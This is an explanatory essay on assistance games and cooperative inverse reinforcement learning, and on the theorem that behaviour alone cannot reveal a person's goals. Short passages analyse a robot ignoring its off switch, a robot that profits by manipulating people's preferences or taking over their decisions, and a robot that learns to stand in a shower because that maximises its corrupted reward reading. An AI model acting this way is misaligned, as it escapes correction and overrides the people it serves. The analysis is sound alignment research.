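# What the designer must still specify in assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

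## How an assistance game works and what its designer writes down

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers usually call the AI system the robot, whether or not it has a body. The robot's score is the person's score, so the robot does well only by finding out what the person wants and acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its other name, CIRL. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he regards CIRL as the simplest case of a broader class of assistance games, but most later authors treat the two names as synonyms.

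Assistance games address an old problem, that people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. In an assistance game, nobody has to write down the right reward in advance, but the designer must still specify which rewards are possible, how probable each one is before the robot has seen anything, and how a person who holds a given one would behave. The robot's conclusions about the person depend on those choices.

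### Planning, and planning in reverse

The game extends a standard description of planning, the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something an agent can do in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

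An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm starts from a record of what somebody did and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. Many reward functions usually fit the same record, so the algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and then maximise it. The first is that the robot adopts the reward function as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily repair this by permanently setting the robot's objective to the person's reward, so that learning changes only how well the robot serves that objective. In an example Hadfield-Menell gave on AXRP, a robot built this way learns the morning routine and the next day has the coffee ready while the person is still washing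 their face.

The second flaw is more fundamental and lies in what IRL assumes about the person. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that IRL treats the robot as a passive observer and the person as an expert who acts as though the robot had nothing to learn. People who know that a robot is watching often behave differently. Someone who wants the robot to take over the coffee will show it where the spare supplies are and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, even though this is not an efficient way to make one cup. People also aren't always experts. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the person is still learning the task.

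In CIRL, the person and the robot both act in the same game. The person can demonstrate or explain, and the robot can ask, or try something and watch the person's reaction. The shared reward already makes teaching and learning worthwhile, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not have to add them as separate objectives.

### The formal definition

A CIRL game is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of the things someone has to specify before play can start:

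M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Θ, the hypothesis space, is the set of reward parameters the robot can consider. R is a family of reward functions, and each reward parameter θ picks one of them. P₀ is a joint probability distribution over the first state and θ, so it includes the robot's prior, which is its probabilities over Θ before it has seen the person act. γ is the discount factor.

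At the start of the game, the first state and θ are drawn from P₀. The person sees θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀. In each round, the two players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other has chosen, and the dynamics then produce the next state. In the 2016 definition, both players choose at the same time. In other versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the person goes first in each round so that the robot can respond immediately.

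In CIRL, both players earn the reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions. Stuart Armstrong stresses in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that the robot computes the reward without ever observing it. The person's behaviour is therefore the robot's only evidence about θ. If the robot could read the true reward after each move, it could correct many mistaken assumptions by trial and error.

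### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simple game about making paperclips and staples, in which each player moves once. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, written (2,0), one of each (1,1), or two staples (0,2). The robot watches and then makes (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90). Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1−θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. A person with θ = 0.9 values a paperclip nine times as much as a staple.

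| Element | In this game | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| States S | Number of paperclips and staples so far, and the round | Designer |
| Actions Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Three options for each player | Designer |
| Dynamics T | New items join the stock; the person acts in round one, the robot in round two | Designer |
| Hypothesis space Θ | Every number from 0 to 1 | Designer |
| Reward family R | θ per paperclip plus 1−θ per staple | Designer |
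| Prior, within P₀ | Uniform: every θ equally likely | Designer |
| Discount factor γ | 1 in the sums below | Designer |
| True reward parameter θ | One number from Θ | Person, through actions |
| Person's policy πᴴ | Which of the three moves the person makes for each θ | Not in the tuple |

The person contributes only a single number, which the robot can learn about only from the person's choice among three moves. The designer has settled everything else. The reward family cannot represent a person who would rather have no staples, because neither item can have negative value. It also excludes someone who wants twenty paperclips but is indifferent to the next seventy, because every paperclip is worth the same. No action by either person could convey these preferences to the robot. The designer also decides whose actions count as the human's. That choice is harder when the robot serves several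 people with conflicting wishes, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case.

Even the one row that belongs to the person depends on the assumption that the person knows θ and that θ does not change. Armstrong objects that people do not know their own values. Asked about this on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that the answer depends on what θ stands for. If θ is what would be good for the person overall, it may well be stable, but it is doubtful that the person can observe it. If θ is what the person feels like today, the person probably knows it, but it will have changed by next week. The definition requires θ to be both known and stable, which is more plausible for a preference between paperclips and staples than for most things people care about.

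### From a belief to an action

Suppose the robot already has some probabilities over θ, with mean m. Since the reward is linear in θ, only the mean matters for the robot's choice, which is what a theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leads one to expect for the phase of a game in which the robot acts alone. The three options have these expected values:

- ninety paperclips: 90m
- fifty of each: 50m + 50(1−m) = 50
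- ninety staples: 90(1−m)

Making ninety paperclips beats the even split when 90m is greater than 50, which means m is above 5/9. Making ninety staples beats it when m is below 4/9. Between the two thresholds, the robot makes fifty of each.

The middle option works as a hedge. If θ is 0.9 and the robot is certain of it, the robot makes ninety paperclips, worth 81 points to the person. A robot that considers 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely has a mean estimate of 0.5, so it splits its production and delivers 50 points whichever value is true. If the robot is certain of 0.1 when the truth is 0.9, it makes ninety staples, worth 9 points. Compared with the best choice, this mistake loses the person 72 points, more than twice the 31 lost when the robot is undecided.

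The robot gets its probabilities from Bayes' rule. It starts with the prior b(θ), sees the person take action a in state s, and computes the posterior b′(θ), its probabilities after the observation:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the robot rescales the results so that they add up to one. The first factor on the right, πᴴ(a | s, θ), is the human model, which gives the probability of the action if the person's reward parameter were θ. The robot therefore shifts weight toward the values of θ that made the action more likely.

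In the simplest version of the example, the robot assumes that the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. It starts from the uniform prior and sees the person make two staples. The human model assigns this action a probability of 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for every other θ, so the posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3. Its mean is 1/6, which is below 4/9, so the robot makes ninety staples.

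If the person behaves as the model assumes, a single observation greatly improves the robot's output. With no observation, the robot's mean for θ would stay at 1/2 and its output would be worth 50 points on average. If it sees the person choose one of the three moves, the average over all values of θ rises to about 66.7. A robot that could see θ directly would average about 67.8, so that one choice gives the robot nearly all the information it can use.

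The same move can tell the robot something different if the designer assumes another human model. If the designer assumes that the person simply makes whatever is worth most immediately, two staples mean only that θ is below 1/2, and the posterior mean is 1/4. If the designer assumes that the person picks at random, every move is equally likely under every θ, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot makes fifty of each whatever it sees. Lazarski and Fisac make the general point that the robot's belief depends on both the observed action and the person's whole policy, because that policy determines the likelihood. To interpret what the person did, the robot needs to know what the same person would have done with other goals.

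### The policy that is missing from the tuple

The robot needs πᴴ to apply Bayes' rule, but the definition of the game does not contain it. The tuple specifies what the person can do and what they would gain by it, but not what they will do. The robot also cannot simply infer the policy from the person's behaviour, because a no-free-lunch theorem shows that behaviour alone does not separate what people want from how they go about getting it, so the designer has to assume a policy.

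Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person and the robot follow the pair of policies that earns the most reward on average, as if they had agreed on it before the person learned θ. To compute such a pair, they reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see part of the state. In this problem, an imaginary coordinator picks the robot's action and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. The reduction shows that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ. But even with three actions for each player and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 combinations at each step.

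That coordinator chooses the person's policy as well as the robot's. The 2016 paper acknowledges that programming both actors this way is infeasible in reality, and Malik and colleagues point out that the resulting robot policy is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. Their method removes the need to search through every rule for the person and no longer requires perfect rationality. It accepts any human policy that depends on how good each action is given the robot's plans, including Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often but not always. The method therefore works with a wider range of human models, but the designer must still know which policy the person follows and supply it.

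Optimal joint play is a less neutral choice than it looks for a designer who knows nothing about the person, because it need not settle what an action means. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one can easily construct games with several optimal pairs of human and robot policies, where the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways depending on the pair. He concludes that finding an optimal pair does not by itself solve the game, since nobody can plan on the person's behalf.

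A reversed code is also possible in the paperclip and staple example, with the robot taking two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A person with θ = 1, who cares only about paperclips, then does best to make two worthless staples and get ninety paperclips from the robot. Each player is responding correctly to the other, but the person scores 90 points instead of the 92 they would get with the ordinary code. If the same person keeps making two staples with a robot that uses the ordinary code, together they produce 92 staples and score zero. Both robots have the same tuple, including the prior. They differ only in their human model, specifically in whether it includes a person who chooses actions to inform the robot.

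Players who meet many times might learn a common code instead of starting with one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, treat this coordination as a separate problem from the difficulty of computing good policies. In their version the game repeats, θ may change between rounds, and the assistant does see the reward after each one. They prove that efficient learning algorithms can achieve, in the long run, at least 1−1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have obtained, and that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. However, the guarantee applies only when the assistant and the human each follow the algorithm designed for them.

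### The same choices at full scale

Assistance games have had little influence on how companies train AI systems. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan (2026) recalls that by 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and then optimise a neural network against it, with no person acting alongside the system. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and were not very fruitful as theory.

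The first of those judgements now looks too strong. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they want. A simulated player working alone completed about 71 per cent of the goal house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the player completed 80 per cent with 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

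The designers of that system had to specify the same items as the designer of the paperclip game. Here θ is a complete block-by-block plan of a house, and Θ contains more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. The prior is a dataset of existing houses from which the training program draws at random, so the assistant would have no reason to expect a player to want a bridge. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one, so a mistake over the front entrance counts the same as a mistake at the back.

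Laidlaw and colleagues built the human policy separately. For the main training experiments, they used a fixed model that imitates human players and chooses actions based on the current state and the goal. Fixing the model makes the person part of the assistant's environment, which leaves a planning problem for the assistant alone. They compared several ways of building the model and chose the most effective, because an assistant with a wrong model of how people communicate may do badly with real people.

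## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants

Without further assumptions, a robot cannot learn both a person's goal and how that person turns goals into actions from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their result is a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no learning method can succeed without assuming something about what is being learned. A designer who does not know how people turn goals into actions therefore cannot leave the robot to learn this from behaviour alone.

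### Planners and rewards

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the states, the actions, the dynamics and the person's entire policy π, which covers what the person would do in every state, including states that never come up. Watching the person longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action and only has to explain the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains the person's skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that reward function and that way of planning would behave exactly as this person does.

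A planner has the same role as the human model in an assistance game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, define the person's policy as a map from a private preference to an action. An observer sees only the map's output for the person's actual preference, but Bayes' rule also requires the outputs for other preferences, which the observer can never see.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

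The central theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that yields π for some reward function is still possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate:

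- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing, and their goals have no effect on what they do.
- **Greedy planner, reward for doing what was done.** The reward is 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other. The greedy planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it returns π. On this account the person is perfectly rational and wanted every one of their mistakes.
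- **Both signs reversed.** The reward is −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The two reversals cancel, so the result is again π. On this account the person always does what they least want to do.

The same reversal works on any pair of planner p and reward function R that produces the observed behaviour π, including the true pair. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour. If someone likes coffee and is fairly good at getting it, their behaviour also fits a person who dislikes coffee and is fairly bad at avoiding it.

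Opposite goals can explain the same rational act. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has them. For this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other. Alice is rational under both because her beliefs about Bob's cards differ between the two explanations, and beliefs are part of the planner.

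Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The formula has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. They also argue that giving simpler pairs a higher probability does not solve the problem.

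A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal account of the result, objected that one ordinary observation is enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he evidently did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions rule out these pairs, but not that they leave only reasonable ones. The sandwich counts against the reversed pair only for someone who already believes, independently of the behaviour, that people seldom want to be stabbed or seldom do the opposite of what they want.

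### Three readings of two paperclips

The paperclip and staple game shows how much can depend on the planner. The robot starts from the uniform prior and sees the person make two paperclips. Suppose the person considers only the value of that first move. An optimal person picks the most valuable of the three moves, an anti-optimal person picks the least valuable, and an indifferent person makes two paperclips whatever θ is.

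| Planner the robot assumes | What two paperclips imply | Posterior mean of θ | Robot makes | Value if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | θ is above 1/2 | 3/4 | 90 paperclips | 81 |
| Anti-optimal | θ is below 1/2 | 1/4 | 90 staples | 9 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 |

The three robots have the same prior, hypothesis space and evidence. If the person made two paperclips a thousand times in a row, none of the robots would revise its conclusion, because all three planners predict exactly that behaviour.

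Letting the robot be unsure about the planner does not help. Suppose it gives probability q to the optimal planner and 1−q to the anti-optimal one. Under the uniform prior, each planner had a one-half chance of producing two paperclips, so the observation does not change q. The posterior mean of θ is 1/4 + q/2, so the robot makes ninety paperclips if q is above 11/18 (about 0.61), ninety staples if q is below 7/18 (about 0.39), and fifty of each in between. The designer chose q, and watching the person make more paperclips would not change it.

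A lopsided prior over θ would break the tie. If the designer had told the robot that most people prefer paperclips, seeing this person choose paperclips would be evidence that they are good at getting what they want. But the robot's conclusion about the planner would then depend on the designer's assumption about goals.

### How much the robot can lose

Since behaviour excludes no reward function, the robot might look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a limit on this approach for a related problem, in which an agent observes its reward through a channel that may distort it. In one of their examples, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it can get the maximum reading by standing there. Armstrong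 and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour by treating it as a distorted version of the best policy.

The limit concerns regret, the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. For any policy π the robot might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

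Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot acts for t steps. The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. The robot's observations are the same under both, so it cannot adapt to the one it is facing. If its policy earns G under R, it earns t − G under 1 − R. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn under R. The robot's regret is then M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These add up to M − m, which is the worst policy's regret under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m completes the argument.

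The bound describes the worst case, so it gives no reason to expect a typical robot to lose half of what is at stake. A robot that assumes the person acts optimally may lose nothing if that assumption is correct, but it cannot be guaranteed to avoid the worst-case loss.

The proof also requires the hypothesis space to contain the mirror image of every reward function, and the paperclip game does not meet this condition. The closest thing to a mirror image of θ is 1−θ. If we add the points earned under θ and 1−θ, ninety paperclips earn 90, as do ninety staples, but fifty of each earn 100 because the robot makes ten more items. The largest possible regret in the robot's turn is 90, when it makes ninety of an item the person considers worthless. If it always makes fifty of each, it never loses more than 40, which is less than the 45 that the bound would require. This protection depends on the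 designer's assumption that nobody dislikes either item.

With many options and no restriction on rewards, the robot can do much worse than half. If it must bring about one of ten outcomes, then however it randomises, at least one outcome has a probability of no more than 1/10. A person who values only that outcome loses, on average, at least 90 per cent of what they could have had. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's description of the potential regret as "near-maximal", which the factor of one half alone would not justify.

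Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose planning for the worst reward function in the feasible set, which is the set of reward functions that fit the evidence. This is useful when the evidence has narrowed the set, but when planners are unrestricted, behaviour rules out no reward functions. A paperclip robot that followed the rule would make fifty paperclips and fifty staples whatever the person did, because that guarantees 50 points.

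### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning was known to be ambiguous long before this theorem, but the older ambiguities are milder. For example, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes also stays the same.

Reward shaping creates another ambiguity. For any function h of the states, we can add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor, without changing the best policy. The person gains a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so over a long run everything cancels except −h of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

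Both ambiguities remain even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this case from one where the observer's model of the person is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers a third case, in which the observer tries to learn the model and the reward function together.

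Economists ran into the milder problem independently. They use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from a series of decisions, often to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little. Past data could not show directly what a tax cut would do, so researchers estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how buyers would respond.

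In the standard economic model, people are rational, but their choices look partly random because the economist cannot observe all their reasons. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. The economist can therefore calculate the difference between two actions' values by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, but cannot recover the values themselves.

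Even an economist who knows the dynamics and the discount factor has too few equations to recover a person's rewards from their choices. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards but only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves |S| more unknowns than equations. (Rawat and Rust's text has "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.) Magnac and Thesmar (2002) wrote in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that little was then known about the identification of these models except John Rust's 1994 result that they are "generically not identified".

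Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that fits any behaviour perfectly. It sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, log π(a | s). With these rewards, the value of every state is the logarithm of the sum of the choice probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore add nothing to an action's value, which is just its immediate reward, and the model returns exactly the probabilities that went into it. The greedy degenerate pair is similar, since it also rewards people for doing whatever they do.

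The fit fails when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter values a café on the left at 2 points and an empty street on the right at 0, and does not care about the turns themselves. The model predicts a left turn about 88 per cent of the time. The trivial estimator gives the left turn a reward of −0.13 and the right turn −2.13. The difference of 2 is correct, but the estimator has assigned it to the turns instead of the café. If the café moves to the other street, the commuter will turn right about 88 per cent of the time, but the estimator will still predict a left turn 88 per cent of the time.

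Economists usually supply the missing |S| equations by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a payoff of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". For example, an economist who assumed that being in the café is worth nothing in itself would match the commuter's original choices perfectly but get the new ones wrong.

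Observing behaviour in more environments can replace the anchor. Before the move, the reward for turning left plus the value of the café is 2 more than the reward for turning right plus the value of the street. After the move, the reward for turning left plus the value of the street is 2 less than the reward for turning right plus the value of the café. Adding the two equations shows that the turns have the same reward, and subtracting them shows that the café is worth 2 more than the street. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof from 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2015) also starts from the fact that behaviour alone does not identify the reward function, and Rawat and Rust report that later work found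 important classes of predictions that hold despite this.

All of these remedies assume that the economist has the right planner. A commuter who values the café at −2 and reliably favours the worse option would also turn left 88 per cent of the time before the move and right 88 per cent of the time after it. Because −p(−R) equals p(R) in every environment, no series of environments can distinguish a planner and reward from the pair formed by negating both.

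An AI system's beliefs can stay hidden even when its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that observers trying to predict a system know what it maximises, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where they have watched it. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their illness. Two models of the disease fit everything the observers have seen. If another drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure, one model favours the first treatment and the other favours the second, so the observers cannot tell which the system will choose.

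### Whether interaction escapes the theorem

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer only watches the person. A robot in an assistance game can also ask questions, try things out and let the person stop it, so it may seem to have a source of information that the theorem doesn't cover.

Answers and corrections are also behaviour. If the state includes the robot's past actions and questions, a person's complete policy includes their answer to every question and when they would press an off switch. In the version of the game studied by Lazarski and Fisac, the person's choice also depends on the robot's current beliefs, which can also go into the state. The one-line proof still works because there is a planner that returns this larger policy for every reward function. Asking questions lets the robot see useful parts of the policy sooner, but the theorem already assumes that the observer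 knows all of it.

Suppose the paperclip robot asks, "Do you prefer paperclips?" and the person says yes. If they answer truthfully, θ is above 1/2. If they always say the opposite of the truth, θ is below 1/2, and if they say yes to everything, the robot has learned nothing. With θ = 0.9, the person again ends up with 81, 9 or 50 points, depending on which planner the robot assumes. The robot could follow up by asking, "Do you answer truthfully?", but all three kinds of person would say yes.

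The robot's incentive to let a person switch it off also depends on how the person's choices relate to what they want. Slides by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, include a theorem that this incentive is positive, and they describe the person as someone who "acts roughly according to θ" (Future of Life Institute, 2019). Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0. If it waits and the person is rational, the person allows the good plans and stops the bad ones, for an average of 0.5. If the person does the reverse, waiting yields an average of −0.5, and the robot does better to ignore the switch. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting yields an average of 0, the same as going ahead.

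Assistance games avoid the theorem by taking the planner as given. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats the assistance game as a signalling game, makes this assumption explicit. The person sends a message about their preferences, the robot interprets it with a formula for how an imperfectly rational person chooses, and both players know the game's parameters. Given that formula, the robot can learn a great deal from the message. The theorem still applies to the designer, who has to get the formula from somewhere other than the person's behaviour.

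An assistant that sees the reward after each round, as in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, can correct a misreading of the person's behaviour if that reward is accurate. But in practice the reward would have to reach the assistant through a sensor or a person's rating. Everitt and colleagues first proved their bound for this situation. Without some assumption about how the sensor reading or rating relates to the true reward, the assistant is no better off.

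A robot that interacts with a person can also change the behaviour it is learning from, a problem that a passive observer does not have. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. Armstrong's informal account illustrates the difficulty with a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may coerce a machine that still wants the first button, free a machine that wanted the second all along, or change what the machine wants. Even someone who has read the machine's entire program cannot tell which explanation is right.

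A robot that can alter people's behaviour in this way has a reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may gain by giving a person a desire that is very easy to satisfy, even if it assigns only a small probability to the altered behaviour reflecting what the person really wants. Even a robot that is certain of the person's true reward function gains by taking over their decisions if the person is not fully rational, because it can make them pursue that reward more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, the usual grounds for objecting to such interference.

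## Whether preferring simple explanations solves the problem

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule of thumb known as Occam's razor. A robot could likewise give less probability to more complicated explanations of people. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this proposal in the second half of their paper. They prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and they argue, without a proof, that the sensible ones are not.

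### How simplicity usually helps

Most no-free-lunch theorems treat all possibilities alike. Suppose someone sees the digits 0101010101 and has to predict the next one. If every sequence of eleven digits is equally probable, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, despite the pattern. A forecaster who gives more probability to sequences with short descriptions will predict 0, because "repeat 01" is shorter than a rule that breaks the pattern after ten digits.

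Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. The complexity K_L(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program in the computer language L that outputs a description of x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain them. A simplicity prior gives each object a probability roughly proportional to 2 to the power of −K_L(x), so every extra bit halves the probability.

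*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) restates a guarantee for a forecaster who weights programs this way. If a 50-bit program correctly describes the process, the forecaster's total loss, measured in bits, never exceeds that program's loss by more than 50, however long the sequence. The prior matters less as the sequence grows because rival programs make different predictions, and those of the wrong programs fail.

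All the planner-reward pairs compatible with a person's policy predict the same behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour cannot correct a prior that ranks them badly.

### Why the absurd pairs are among the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann start from six basic operations:

1. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Run a planner on its reward function to get a policy.
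4. Reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner, which always returns that policy.
6. Turn a policy into a reward function that pays 1 for following it and 0 otherwise.

Combinations of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, produce the indifferent planner with zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done, and adding operation 4 reverses both signs. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three combinations F₁, F₂ and F₃, and they add operation 4 on its own as F₄. They then measure how much the four can lengthen a description:

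F-complexity of L = max over (p, R) and i of [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)]

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann expect c to be small in any sensible language, since each operation is easy to program. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and stores the best one so far.

The main proposition is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy. The proof is that applying F₁, F₂ or F₃ to the simplest compatible pair gives a degenerate pair, which by the definition of c is at most c bits longer than the original. This works because every compatible pair contains the policy, since running the pair produces the policy, and the degenerate pairs contain almost nothing else.

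A second proposition shows that the complexities of (p, R) and the sign-reversed pair (−p, −R) differ by at most c, because F₄ is one of the four combinations and applying it twice restores the original pair. The competent coffee lover and the incompetent coffee hater are therefore about equally simple to describe.

Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability, because a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. But a gap this small depends on details of the description language that have nothing to do with the person. In the paperclip and staple game, suppose the robot keeps its uniform prior over θ and applies the simplicity prior only to the optimal and anti-optimal planners. If the anti-optimal planner takes one more bit to write down, the optimal planner has a probability of 2/3. That is above the threshold of 11/18, so when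 the person makes two paperclips, the robot makes ninety more. In a language where "pick the worst" takes one bit fewer than "pick the best", the robot makes ninety staples instead.

### The part that is still a conjecture

The two propositions establish that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that they are simpler than the pair we want the robot to find. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about when the person is being rational. If a reasonable pair were the simplest, it could be up to 2ᶜ times as probable as the degenerate pairs. They conjecture that no reasonable pair is close to the simplest. They do not try to prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and that definition would probably already solve the problem by giving a robot something to search for.

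The length of a pair is roughly the length of the policy plus the number of bits needed to specify the pair once the policy is known. That number of bits is tiny for the degenerate pairs, and the conjecture is essentially that it is large for a reasonable pair.

Human biases are detailed, which is part of the case for the conjecture. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify the size of this anchoring effect, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine and how much it varies between individuals. More generally, the pair must contain enough information to calculate how much reward the person loses through mistakes in every state. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs because the loss is the same in every state.

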